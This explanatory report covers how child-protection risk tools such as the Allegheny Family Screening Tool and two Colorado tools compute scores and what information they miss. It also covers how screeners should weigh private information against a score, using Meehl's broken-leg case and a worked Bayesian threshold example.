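# Information available to algorithmic risk tools and to human decision-makers in public services

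## How a risk score enters a decision about a family

An algorithmic risk tool is a statistical model that ranks people or households by the predicted chance of some future event. A public agency runs the model on records it already holds, and a staff member reads the resulting risk score before deciding what to do about a case. Judges in parts of the United States see such scores when they decide on bail, and *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) reported on software used across the country to predict who would offend again. Some employment offices profile job-seekers by their risk of long-term unemployment, and some police forces grade reports of domestic violence by the risk of a further assault.

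The Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) is one of the most closely studied of these tools. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which has 1.2 million people and includes Pittsburgh, introduced it in August 2016. The county's Department of Human Services (DHS) uses it to help decide which reports of suspected child maltreatment to investigate. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) describes it as the first automated predictive model to inform decisions in child protection. Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan helped build the tool.

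### From the phone call to the decision

In this invented example, which follows the county's actual steps, a teacher phones the child abuse hotline about two brothers, aged 8 and 10, who keep coming to school hungry and in dirty clothes. Child protection staff call such a report a referral. This one would be ordinary. Rittenhouse and colleagues counted inadequate physical care in 29 per cent of nearly 80,000 referrals of this legal type from 2010 to 2019, more than any other allegation. Schools made 13 per cent of the reports.

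State staff first place the referral under one of two Pennsylvania statutes. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse or severe neglect, and the county must start investigating every one within 24 hours. General Protective Services (GPS) referrals cover neglect, truancy, parents' drug use and similar concerns. The county can screen a GPS referral in, which means sending an investigator, or screen it out, which means closing it without an investigation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince (2023), in *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool for Allegheny County*, put the GPS share at about 82 per cent of referrals in the period from late 2019. The teacher's call is a GPS referral, and the AFST score plays a part only in GPS referrals.

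A call screener in Allegheny County writes down the teacher's account, finds out who else lives in the home, and looks everyone up in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from child welfare, the jail and other services. Screeners could also do this before 2016, but they had little time and no common method. *Developing Predictive Risk Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Allegheny County DHS, 2019) notes that a screener might consider a father's recent trouble with the law in one referral, while the same fact was ignored in another. The county also had no way to check whether anyone had opened the records.

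Next the screener runs the AFST, which computes a score for each child in the home and displays only the highest. Someone must first enter the names and the allegation. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince report that the county added data entry specialists in 2018, partly because at busy times staff were already sorting referrals by how severe they seemed at first sight, so a score that arrived late was of little use to them.

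*Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues, 2022) describes the hand-over that follows, based on about 37 hours of observing and interviewing the staff. The screener weighs the score with the allegation and the records, and recommends screening the referral in or out. A supervisor receives the recommendation, the case report and the score, and makes the decision. The supervisor may disagree with the screener, the score or both, and may send the referral back for more facts. Staff can also visit the home before they decide, a step the county calls a field screen. Allegheny County DHS reported in an April 2024 review of research on such tools that the office makes more than 80 screening decisions a day.

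The score directly affects only the supervisor's decision whether to have the brothers' referral investigated. If the supervisor screens it in, it goes to an investigator who never sees the score and has 60 days to visit the home, talk to teachers and relatives, and judge whether the family needs services. In the most serious cases, a court orders a child's removal from home.

### What the score predicts

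The AFST estimates the chance that, if the county investigates, a court will order the child's removal within two years of the referral. Removal is the model's target outcome, meaning the event that developers train it to predict. Version 1 of the AFST had two target outcomes, each with its own model. One model predicted removal, and the other predicted whether a child whose referral the county screened out would be referred again within two years. The screener saw the higher of the two scores. The developers dropped the second model in version 2. Repeated calls can come from a custody dispute as easily as from danger to a child, and Black children are most over-represented at the referral stage, so a model that predicted future referrals reproduced that imbalance.

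Allegheny County DHS's current public page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the prediction as the likelihood that a child will experience harm within two years. This description is loose because the tool predicts removal, which is a court's decision, and a child can suffer harm that never leads to removal.

Developers build such a model from past cases whose outcomes they already know. *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019) describes building version 2 from 45,801 records of children whose referrals the county had screened in from April 2010 to July 2014. Each record paired one child with one referral and contained 451 features, or single pieces of data, such as the number of days since a family member last used a behavioural health service. Each record also showed whether the child had been removed from home within two years.

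Training then means searching for a set of weights, one for each feature, that best separates the children who were later in foster care from those who were not. In the standard form of such a model the predicted probability p is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), with z = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

where the x's are the features and the b's are the weights. A large positive weight pushes the probability up whenever its feature is present. The developers chose a method called LASSO, which penalises large weights and so drives the weights of unhelpful features to exactly zero; 126 features survived. The procedure has no notion of cause. If families with a certain history lost their children more often in 2010–2014, that history gets a positive weight, whether it made the home dangerous or merely tended to go along with danger.

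The developers kept 13,577 records out of the training data to test the model. Given a random pair of children, one removed by a court and one not, version 2 gave the removed child the higher probability about 76 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. The published figure for version 1 was a little higher, but it was inflated because some siblings were split between the training and test data, so the test cases were not entirely new to the model.

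Finally, the developers divide the ranked predictions into twenty equal bands. A score of 20 places a child in the top five per cent by predicted probability, 19 in the next five per cent, and so on down to 1. Because the score is a rank, equal steps in score do not mean equal steps in risk. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) report that for a similar tool in Colorado, the probability of removal from home is under 0.5 per cent at a score of 1, 14 per cent at 15, and 48 per cent at 20. The probability therefore rises much more between 15 and 20 than between 1 and 15.

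### The default rule in Allegheny County

For most referrals, the screener sees the score on a bar running from green to red, and no rule ties it to a decision. For the highest and lowest scores, the software enters a default decision, which stands unless someone changes it. The county calls these defaults the high-risk and low-risk protocols. A human decision that goes against the score or its rule is called an override. To screen out a high-risk referral, a supervisor must override the default and write down why.

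The county has changed the model and the cut-offs, so any description of the rule needs a date. The table below combines the chronology in Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince with descriptions from the county and the developers.

| In force from | Model | Default to screen in | Default to screen out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 August 2016 | Version 1 | Score of 18 or more | None |
| 29 November 2018 | Version 2 | 18 or more, with a child aged 16 or under | 10 or less, with every child 12 or older |
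| 23 July 2019 | Version 3 | No change | No change |
| 26 October 2019 | Version 3 | No change | 12 or less, with every child 7 or older |

Under version 1, the county called the screen-in "mandatory", although supervisors could override it and did so in about a quarter of cases. The county's later description of that rule included no age condition. The age condition in the current high-risk rule is slightly unclear, because the developers' definition includes 16-year-olds, while the on-screen notice and the county's 2024 review refer to children under 16. Accounts of the low-risk rule also differ. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince describe a supervisor overriding it, whereas Rittenhouse and colleagues write that a screener can screen in a low-risk referral without a supervisor's approval.

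Version 3 appears to be the version in use in 2026. Rittenhouse and colleagues call it the most recent version in an article published in July 2026. The county's public page describes the AFST as a working tool but doesn't name a version. The county's latest detailed account of the protocols, from April 2024, matches the last row of the table except for the wording about age 16.

Small changes of this kind can reverse what the software proposes for the same family. Vaithianathan and colleagues give the example of two children with removal scores of 12 and 7 and re-referral scores of 15 and 11. Version 1 displayed 15, but removing only the re-referral model would change the display to 12. If these children were the two brothers, aged 8 and 10, a 12 would have left the screener free to decide either way until October 2019. Since then, it would have produced a low-risk notice and a default to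 close the case.

When version 2 was introduced, the high-risk protocol covered 24 per cent of referrals and the low-risk protocol covered 4 per cent. The high-risk share exceeds 15 per cent, even though the protocol covers three score bands of five per cent each, because the bands rank individual children and a referral takes the score of its highest-scoring child. Under both protocols, the screener sees a notice instead of the score. The screener therefore cannot tell an 18 from a 20, although on the Colorado figures the gap between neighbouring scores is probably widest in that range.

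### A team and a score without a default in Colorado

The Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran a trial from November 2020 to March 2022 uses a tool closely related to the AFST but follows a very different routine. A hotline worker records the allegation, and a team reviews most referrals the next weekday morning. Three or four teams meet each day, each with about five social workers, including at least one supervisor. One member looks up the family in several sources while a colleague types the main points into a shared document. Someone reads the full account of the call aloud. Then a team member, usually the supervisor, may open the tool and read out the scores.

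Screening teams are not required to use the risk score. Managers encouraged them to consult it, and according to the notes they did so in at least 73 per cent of the cases where it was available, but no score makes screening a referral in or out the default. Each team discusses a referral until it reaches a unanimous decision. The teams screen in about 30 per cent of referrals, and many of the families who are screened out never learn that someone reported them.

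The training that these workers received before the trial included two instructive cases. A child with no history at the agency but a clear allegation of sexual abuse may well get a low score, and state law requires an investigation all the same. A child with a long history will probably score high, yet the agency should not investigate if the new allegation does not amount to abuse or neglect in law. Both cases turn on the present allegation, which the Colorado model does not use at all. (The AFST has included the type of allegation since version 2.)

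### Supporting a decision and making it

A tool makes a decision when nobody is free to depart from its output. By that test, neither county lets its tool make decisions, and Allegheny describes the AFST as "designed to support, not replace, professional judgment". But Allegheny's tool does more than inform supervisors, because it sets a default. A supervisor who does nothing about a high-risk referral has in effect approved an investigation, and only has to give an explanation when disagreeing with the default. In Colorado, a team that ignores the score still has to reach its own decision.

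Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince compared decision records from the months before August 2016, when there was no tool, with those from late October 2019 onwards, adjusting for differences in the children's characteristics. The chance of being screened in rose from 56 to 77 per cent for children in the high-risk protocol, but barely changed, from 53 to 52 per cent, for children with high scores outside it. The protocol's default of screening children in may explain only part of this difference, because the protocol also covers the most extreme scores, which people may act on without any rule. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Wildeman (2026) found from transcripts of caseworkers' discussions that they disregarded middling scores and paid attention to very high and very low ones. The county also changed other policies between the two periods, and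 the pandemic began during the second.

In both places, a person can set the score aside, and the case for allowing this depends on what the person can add. The screener has heard the teacher describe the two brothers this week and can call back to ask more. But as Rittenhouse and colleagues point out, the screener does not learn what happened to earlier families after making a recommendation, whereas the model's weights are derived from tens of thousands of such outcomes. The question is what the worker knows about this family that the score leaves out, and what the records behind the score contain that the worker has not taken in.

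## What the tools' documentation shows they can and cannot see

The developers of these tools publish methodology reports that name the databases behind a score and, in Allegheny County's case, the individual features. Readers can compare these lists with what a worker hears on the phone and looks up to see where the two overlap. Three tools have enough documentation for this comparison: the AFST, the Douglas County Decision Aide in Colorado, and the tool in the unnamed Colorado county where Grimon and Mills ran their trial. Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology led the development of all three. Each uses a scale of 1 to 20 to score the chance of removal within two years, and they differ mainly in the records they use.

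### What goes into each score

Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues (2017) describe the records behind version 1 of the AFST in *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions*. They linked child welfare files to records of Allegheny County Jail bookings, juvenile probation, public benefits and behavioural health services (mental health and addiction treatment), and to the poverty rate of the family's ZIP code. They built more than 800 candidate features from this data, and the final model gave weights to 112 of them. Version 2, introduced in late 2018, added birth records and the type of allegation, but no longer included the benefit records or most of the behavioural health fields.

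*Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County* (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool that uses a much narrower range of data, drawn only from the state's child welfare system and eligibility records for public benefits. The tool has no data on parents' contact with the criminal justice system, although the screening teams in Douglas County are supposed to look up court records for every referral they discuss.

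The tool in the trial county uses statewide child welfare records, demographic details and a limited amount of case management data from social services. Grimon and Mills report that most of its predictive power comes from the child's and other household members' past involvement with child protection. About 71 per cent of the children in their sample had such a family history. The tool still scored the other 29 per cent, using whatever other data was on file.

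| Tool | Data sources | Target outcome | Chance of removal at a score of 20 | Information not used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFST version 1 (2016–2018) | Child welfare, county jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health with diagnoses, public benefits, local poverty rate | Removal within two years; new referral within two years | No single figure, because the score mixed two outcomes | Type of present allegation; birth, homelessness and school records |
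| AFST version 2 (from late 2018) | Child welfare with allegation type, county jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health without diagnoses, birth records, local poverty rate | Removal within two years | About 55 per cent | Public benefits; diagnoses; the caller's account |
| Douglas County Decision Aide (2019 version) | Child welfare, eligibility for public benefits | Removal within two years | 35 per cent | Parents' criminal justice records; the present allegation |
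| Colorado trial county (2020–2022) | Statewide child welfare, some social services case data, demographics | Removal within two years | 48 per cent | The present allegation; race, ethnicity and disability |

The same score therefore stands for different probabilities. A 20 meant a 48 per cent predicted chance of removal in the trial county and, according to Wildeman and colleagues, 35 per cent in Douglas County, also in Colorado. In the AFST version 2 test data, which covered only referrals that the county had investigated, about 55 per cent of referrals with a child at 20 led to a removal. The score is a ranking, so the probability attached to it depends on how often courts remove children in the population being scored. Douglas County's lower figure may partly reflect its wealth, as it had a median household income of about $109,000 and the lowest poverty rate in Colorado, but differences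 in the models and their data may also play a part.

The number of features is a poor guide to how much a tool covers. The Douglas County tool has 460 predictors from its two databases because its developers derived many predictors from each fact. Similarly, in version 2 of the AFST, one feature counts the months a parent spent in the county jail in the last year, another gives the same stay as a percentage of months, and a third counts the months over three years. Other features measure jail stays for the alleged perpetrator and for other children in the referral. Of the 126 features with a weight, 13 come from the jail's records.

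More kinds of data don't necessarily make a ranking more accurate. The trial county's model had fewer kinds than the AFST, but Grimon and Mills report that it too ranked a removed child above another child 76 per cent of the time. They point to the size of its training data, about 500,000 records from across the state. Over a whole population, a long child welfare history seems to provide much of the predictive information that jail records would add. But it can't replace those records in a case where a father has just come out of prison and the family has no child welfare history.

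The developers of version 1 warned that a strong predictor could drop out of the model because it overlapped with others that stayed in. A fact missing from the feature list may therefore still influence the score through those other features. Version 2, for example, has no benefit records, but it includes the local poverty rate and whether Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the child's birth. A screener who raised the score because "it leaves out that they are poor" would count some of that poverty twice. Workers in the trial could not have checked for this, because the developers and the county agreed not to disclose which features the model had kept.

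### How information goes missing

Suppose the grandmother of the two hungry brothers from the teacher's call has started coming by every afternoon to cook for them. No agency keeps a record of that, so no tool can use it. If the screener adds her to the referral, the AFST can look up her past referrals and whether she is currently in jail, but it has no field for her cooking. Adding her could raise the children's scores, even though the screener added her because she makes the home safer.

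Other facts are recorded only in prose. The teacher may have said that the younger boy hides food in his bag, and the screener will have typed it into the account of the call. The Colorado tool could not use this text, because the developers kept all processing on state servers to protect families' privacy, and the text of new referrals in the trial county never goes to those servers. Oregon's Department of Human Services likewise described the state's screening tool as using child welfare administrative data and "no text or voice information" (Oregon DHS, 2019).

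The AFST includes the present allegation only as a category. Vaithianathan and colleagues list 14 yes-or-no fields for it in version 2, among them truancy, neglect, physical maltreatment, and sexual abuse or exploitation. A child who told a nurse about abuse yesterday and a child whose neighbour has a vague suspicion can have the same "yes" in the same field. The brothers' referral would most naturally be categorised as inadequate physical care, but feature selection left no field for a present allegation of that kind. The model counts earlier allegations of inadequate physical care but gives a new one no weight of its own.

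Until 2018, the county deliberately left the type of allegation out of the model. It reasoned that the model was best at predicting long-term risk and that the screener could weigh the present allegation alongside the score, according to Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019). Staff asked for the allegation type to be added, and the county "yielded" because including it gave them more confidence in the score. Screeners using version 1 could treat the score as a summary of past history and the call as new information. Since version 2, the score has already included part of the call, so screeners have to judge how much of the new information it already reflects.

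The county left race out by choice as well, after the developers found that including it did not make the predictions substantively better. The documents give a technical reason for the removal of public benefit records in 2018. The incoming data had changed and no longer matched the data the developers had used to build the model. Behavioural health data had also changed, because agencies had redefined and regrouped diagnoses, and nobody could translate the old categories into the new ones. Version 1 counted events connected with substance use and with particular disorders. Version 2 includes only whether a person ever received a behavioural health service and how many days ago the last one was, so it cannot distinguish a parent's treatment for opioid addiction from counselling after a bereavement.

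The tools lack some records that other organisations hold. The AFST's jail data come only from the Allegheny County Jail, so a father's six months in a neighbouring county's jail do not appear. The treatment data cover only publicly funded services, so they omit rehabilitation that a mother paid for herself or through her employer's insurance. Version 1 used no school data because the county had agreements with only some of its school districts, and version 2 did not add any. The brothers' school made the referral, but their attendance is not in the model. Colorado covers child welfare history better because its records are statewide, and a family that moves between counties should keep its file. The models in both states excluded hospital records, which researchers used only to check the scores afterwards.

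Pennsylvania law requires the child welfare system to delete an unfounded report after one year and 120 days. A founded report can stay on file for five years and 120 days after the report or the end of services, or until the child is 23. Once a report is deleted, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) can no longer use it, although a screener who remembers it might.

The records that remain on file may be out of date. For a 10-year-old, the birth-record features on the mother's education, marital status and smoking describe the household as it was a decade ago. The model can also miss recent changes. Wildeman and colleagues describe a referral in Douglas County where the caller mentioned that the parents, who had a history of alcohol abuse, had been sober for two weeks. The model could not use this information. In several other cases, a family was already in contact with social workers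 or a substance abuse counsellor, and the team gave this as its reason for not opening a new investigation.

Delays can also arise inside the computer systems. Douglas County's tool depends on an overnight job that matches each new referral to the state's records, so the score arrives a day later and cannot help with an emergency. In Allegheny County, some features at first drew on the tables where data are eventually stored, but at the time of the call the data were still in temporary tables. The developers had not run into this problem when they built the model because historical data are already complete when they are analysed.

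Finally, information can be attached to the wrong person. The Allegheny system links records with a matching algorithm that estimates whether two entries belong to the same individual. Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that the algorithm misses some duplicates, so a score may leave out everything filed under a person's second identity number. In principle, such matching can also merge the records of two people with similar names. Even when records are matched correctly, a score may reflect the history of an adult the child does not live with. In one Douglas County referral, the team thought that allegations against a biological parent with whom the child did not stay overnight had inflated the score. The child was temporarily living with a new step-parent.

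The model cannot distinguish most of these gaps from true zeros. In version 2 of the AFST, a feature is set to zero when the data needed to compute it are missing. The developers added separate markers for missing data in many categories, such as the father's education on the birth record. But a father who was jailed only in another county has zero months in jail, the same value as a father who was never jailed. The county withholds the score only when it has nothing beyond basic details such as age, gender and address for anyone in the referral. In April 2017 this applied to about 10 per cent of incoming referrals.

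### Records that workers have no time to read

Human screeners also work from incomplete information. In Allegheny County, they had access to some records that version 1 of the AFST did not use, such as homelessness services records, but they had little time to read the records available to them. A search has to cover the child, siblings, both parents, the alleged perpetrator and any other adult at the address, across several services. The county received 15,768 referrals in 2017. Between 4 and 15 screeners were on duty at any one time, and a typical referral took 30 to 60 minutes. The AFST computes its features for every child in a referral as soon as someone clicks a button.

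Wildeman and colleagues used transcripts of team meetings in Douglas County to measure how long this reading took. Teams spent about 12 minutes on an average referral, including roughly 3 minutes on the family's history with child protection and the courts. One caseworker spoke of referrals with 29 earlier entries. Three minutes would allow about six seconds for each entry, though teams presumably spent longer on such families.

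Examples of records that a tool uses but workers cannot open at all are harder to find. The most likely example is the benefit eligibility data in Douglas County, because the developers mention only the child welfare system and court records when they describe what teams consult. In the trial county, Grimon and Mills found that workers could look up nearly all the information in the model before and during the trial. The tool combined this information into a number, using weights that no worker could have derived from experience. The teams also had the account of the call, notes on any contact with the criminal justice system, and details they remembered from past investigations.

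In principle, the team in that county had access to almost all the information the tool had, and a good deal more. But a team may not take in everything available before deciding, so a summary can still be useful.

### The ACLU's objections to the data

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights organisation, disputes the assumption made so far that missing information is a defect more data might repair. Allegheny County gave the ACLU historical data with about 800 variables for each family, the weights of several versions of the AFST, and three months of data from live use in early 2021. The resulting audit, *The Devil is in the Details*, treats choices about data as policy decisions that developers made without meaningful democratic oversight.

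The ACLU objects to the county's stated goal of making decisions "based on as much information as possible". It argues that this comes at the expense of communities that the police, the courts and behavioural health agencies already watch more closely than others. The county's description of its sources supports this argument, since the treatment records cover only publicly funded care. A mother treated for depression in public care can have years of appointments on file, while a mother with the same depression who could pay for private care has none and so keeps her treatment private.

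The ACLU also objects that families remain "marked in perpetuity" because they cannot change many of the features. The feature list for version 2 partly supports this. It includes whether the alleged perpetrator was ever in the county jail, whether a parent was ever on juvenile probation and how old the mother was when the child was born, none of which good conduct can change. Many other features stop counting over time, since those for past referrals and services mostly cover the last 90, 180, 365 or 548 days, and deleted reports drop out entirely. How much of a typical family's score comes from the permanent features depends on the weights, which the county releases only on request.

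Another complaint is that the model scores each child but the screener sees only one result for the household. In the ACLU's example, a call concerns the youngest of three children, who are aged 5, 10 and 15 and have scores of 5, 10 and 18 respectively. The screener would see a high-risk notice for the whole family. In the ACLU's analysis, grouping by household put 33 per cent of Black households under the high-risk protocol, compared with 20 per cent of other households. The county defends the approach with reasons that predate the tool. Its staff have to assess every child in a referral, and they told the developers that the label "victim" is somewhat arbitrary. This justifies scoring every child, but it doesn't explain why the screener shouldn't see each child's score.

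The ACLU asked the county for comment in January and February 2023 and had received none by the time it published, but earlier documents address several of the objections. In 2019 the county said that past reports help to predict removal whether or not an investigation confirmed them. It also accepted that criminal justice history and other features are correlated with race, possibly because of institutional bias, and that it should therefore keep monitoring the results. It denied that using public services always counts against a family. In version 1, receiving benefits was associated with a lower score for 45 per cent of families, compared with similar families that did not receive them. This is a fair reply to the claim that every record counts against a family, but benefits did not lower the score for the majority, and the figure does not cover jail or probation records.

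The developers' main evidence that the score reflects more than official attention comes from linking referrals to records from the children's hospital that most families in the county use. The hospital treats both rich and poor families. After a high-risk referral under version 2, a child's odds of coming in with an injury were 1.73 times those of other referred children. This is good evidence that the administrative records contain information about real harm. The link was weaker for Black children (an odds ratio of 1.41, against 1.89 for other children), as would be expected if Black families' records contain more official contact for the same amount of danger. The gap could have other causes, such as differences in how often families take an injured child to hospital.

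The ACLU quotes the developers' admission that a cut-off for selecting features in version 1 was "rather arbitrary". This criticism applies less to version 2, where the developers replaced the hand-picked cut-offs with LASSO and tuned it by testing its accuracy on held-back parts of the data. People still made the more important choice of which databases to use.

### What case notes could add

Much of what the databases lack is already in agency files as prose. The best measure of the difference between structured data and written notes comes from Washington State, where investigators produced both for the same families. The structured data came from a form called the Washington Assessment of Risk Model, on which investigators rated a series of factors from 0 (no risk) to 5 (high risk). *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) uses an older dataset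 of 2,000 cases in which researchers had coded the notes, and compares those codes with the ratings factor by factor.

When the notes described a risk, the form sometimes recorded "no risk" for the same factor. This happened in 31.5 per cent of such cases for an unsafe home, 27 per cent for economic hardship, 25 per cent for medical evidence of sexual abuse and 23 per cent for a lack of basic resources, but in less than 10 per cent for medical evidence of physical injury. There were also errors in the other direction. When the notes recorded that a child was not at risk from being unable to protect himself or herself, the form still gave a rating of moderate or higher in 45 per cent of cases.

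These percentages do not show that the notes were right and the forms wrong. The same caseworker wrote both, sometimes at different times and with a different question in mind. Saxena and colleagues give the example of a caseworker who rates sexual abuse as high risk on the form because it happened, but writes in the notes that no danger remains because the mother has since protected the child. Either document would mislead someone who read it alone. Each also covered some risk factors that the other left out.

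The structured data also contains opinion. When Saxena and colleagues modelled the overall risk rating, one of the strongest predictors was the parent's "cooperation with agency", which caseworkers score from their own impressions. If a mother got on badly with one investigator, that would carry over into any model trained on the form. The AFST's published features are mostly counts, dates and categories rather than such ratings, so the Washington mismatch rates don't apply to it. The study does show how much information can be lost when someone who knows a case has to record it in fixed categories.

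Computers can now analyze the text of case notes directly. In earlier work, Saxena's group used automated text analysis on child welfare notes to trace the constraints on caseworkers and the work that official data don't record. In their 2026 paper, Grimon and Mills applied sentence transformers to the notes that screening teams typed during the trial, to study how the score affected what teams discussed. Sentence transformers are language models that turn a passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. Neither group used the text to calculate a risk score.

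In May 2026, the IBM Center for The Business of Government published a report by David Schwartz on AI tools that summarize complex case histories, help with documentation and answer questions about policy. Several states already use early versions of these tools. Schwartz recommends that agencies start with low-risk uses, keep sensitive data under local control and leave decisions about a child's safety to people.

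Such a summary most directly addresses the worker's shortage of time. If a family has 29 earlier referrals, a language model can process them all in the minutes before a meeting and flag that the last five concern the same custody dispute. It could also restore detail that categories remove, such as the difference between a child's own disclosure and a neighbour's suspicion, and include the two weeks of sobriety if the caller mentioned them. It might also flag that an old allegation concerns a parent who no longer lives with the child.

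Using the text in a score is a bigger step. Developers would need the written accounts of many thousands of past referrals, stored with their outcomes, and permission to process them. In the Colorado trial county, that would mean reversing the arrangement that keeps call narratives off the state servers. A team that reads a call aloud and then opens a score based on the same call would also have less to add to the score. It would have to guess how much weight the model had put on each sentence.

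Other gaps would remain whatever software was used. Language models cannot recover a jail stay that another county has not shared, treatment that a parent paid for privately, or a report deleted as the law requires. If two people's files have been merged by mistake, a fluent summary may make the error harder to spot. Notes contain only what someone wrote down. They will include the caseworker's view of an uncooperative parent, because caseworkers record such things, but they will mention the brothers' grandmother only if the teacher happened to know about her or the screener rang back and asked who was at home in the afternoons.

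## When information missing from the score should change the decision

In a 1954 book comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, the American psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a sociologist whose equation gives a Professor X a 0.84 probability of going to the cinema on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor broke a thigh bone a few days ago and is immobilised in a hip cast, and anyone who knew this would abandon the 0.84 estimate.

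Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, retell this story, known to psychologists as the broken-leg case, and accept that it points to a real weakness in formulas. Each exceptional fact may be too rare for a developer to include, but there are many different ones, and together they may affect a sizeable share of cases.

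### Why people see too many broken legs

Meehl still thought that people should rarely override a formula. Grove had gathered 136 studies that compared human and mechanical predictions of health or behaviour. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them, the two were about equal in another 64, and the human experts were more accurate in 8. In most of these studies, the experts had all the information the formula used and more. In one from 1943, college counsellors predicted first-year grades. They had the aptitude score and school grades used in the equation, as well as personality and interest tests, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. The equation was about as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

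Grove and Meehl conclude from simple arithmetic that an expert who does no better than a formula overall cannot have been right in more than half of the cases where the expert overrode it. When the expert and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in their accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If the outcome is yes or no, exactly one of them is right in each of those cases. For example, if an expert overrides the formula in 20 cases out of 100 and is right in 8 of them, the formula is right in the other 12, and the expert makes four fewer correct predictions overall.

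Grove and Meehl say that such overrides "tend to be incorrect". That is fair for the 64 studies in which the formula was more accurate, but in the 64 near-ties the overrides must have been right about half the time. The arithmetic also gives both kinds of error equal weight. A child protection agency might accept overrides that send out an investigator even if only one in four proves right, provided that child was in serious danger.

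They also argue that the hip cast is an unusually good reason to override a prediction. Anyone can check that the professor is wearing it, and everybody knows that a person in a hip cast is unlikely to go to the cinema. Screeners seldom have facts that are so easy to verify and interpret. The Douglas County caller who reported two weeks of sobriety may have been mistaken, and the screening team had no measure of how much two weeks of sobriety reduces the risk to a child.

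In many disagreements with a formula, people know no special fact and are weighing the same facts less consistently. Grove and Meehl point out that these disagreements could outweigh a smaller number of well-founded overrides and make decisions worse overall. If research confirmed this, they would advise experts to set a high threshold for overriding the formula. In 1996 they knew of no study that had examined the question, though researchers have since examined overrides in child protection records.

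### Features, private information and the threshold for acting

*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) describes the problem using three variables. Y is the outcome, such as removal from home. X is the set of features available to the model. Z is the set of unobservables, facts that influence Y but are missing from X. The worker may know some of Z, which is the worker's private information. A score estimates the probability of Y given X, but the worker needs the probability of Y given both X and Z.

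A fact in Z should change the decision only if it still helps to predict Y once X is known and moves the risk across the threshold for acting. A caller's report that the neighbours have been worried about a family for years may add little, because the score may already include nine past referrals from those neighbours. A fact that raises a child's risk from 45 to 60 per cent would not change the decision if the agency would have investigated at 45 per cent, as it probably would.

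The threshold follows from the costs of the two possible errors. Let M be the cost of screening out a child who then comes to harm, and U the cost of investigating a family whose child was safe. If the probability of harm is p, screening out has an expected cost of p × M and screening in has an expected cost of (1 − p) × U. Investigating is the better choice when

p × M > (1 − p) × U, which is the same as p > U / (U + M).

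Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, illustrate their theory with the decision whether to carry an umbrella. A person loses 100 points if caught in the rain without one and 50 for carrying one on a dry day, so an umbrella is worth taking when the chance of rain is above 50/150, or one third. If a county considers a missed case of harm four times as bad as a needless investigation, its threshold for investigating is a 20 per cent chance of harm.

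Staffing can also set the threshold. If investigators can visit only 30 per cent of referred families and start with those at highest risk, the effective threshold is the risk of the last family they have time to visit. The formula also assumes that an investigation prevents the harm, which is often too optimistic.

### A worked example

A score of 15 in the Colorado trial county implies a 14 per cent chance of removal. Suppose for now that removal is a good stand-in for serious harm, and that the threshold is 20 per cent. Based on the score alone, the team would screen out the referral.

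Bayes' rule gives the correct way to add a new fact. It is easiest to apply to odds, meaning the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Here the odds are 0.14/0.86, or 0.163, and

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio compares children with the same score. It is the share of those later harmed for whom the fact is true, divided by the share of the others for whom it is true. The ratios in the table are invented.

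| What the worker learns | Ratio used | New odds | New risk | Decision at a 20 per cent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the score | 1 | 0.163 | 14 per cent | Screen out |
| A serious current allegation | 4 | 0.651 | 39 per cent | Screen in |
| A reassuring fact | 1/4 | 0.041 | 4 per cent | Screen out |
| A criminal record that the score already includes | 3, but should be 1 | 0.488 | 33 per cent (false) | Screen in, by mistake |

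Of the two pieces of information, only the allegation changes the decision. With a threshold of 10 per cent, where a missed harm counts as nine times as bad as a needless investigation, only the reassuring fact would change it. The score alone would lead to an investigation, the allegation would confirm that decision, and the reassuring fact would bring the risk below the threshold. So the facts most worth calling the teacher back about depend on whether the family's score is above or below the threshold.

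### Double counting

The last row of the table shows double counting, which means adjusting a score for a fact it already includes. The worker may be right that a parent's criminal record is three times as common among children who later come to harm, but the model has already raised the family's score for that record. A family with a record that still scores 14 per cent must look safer in other respects than a family that scores 14 per cent without one. If the model has weighted the record correctly, the ratio among children with the same score is 1 and the risk stays at 14 per cent.

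Whether to adjust for a parent's criminal record depends on what data the tool already includes. The AFST includes jail records, so a screener in Pittsburgh who adds weight for a father's time in the county jail is probably counting it twice. The Douglas County tool has no criminal justice data, so a team there has good reason to adjust for a parent's record. But it should not use the full factor of three, because parents with criminal records also tend to have longer child welfare histories, which the tool does include. If the ratio among children with the same score were 1.5, the risk would rise to just under 20 per cent and the referral would stay below the threshold.

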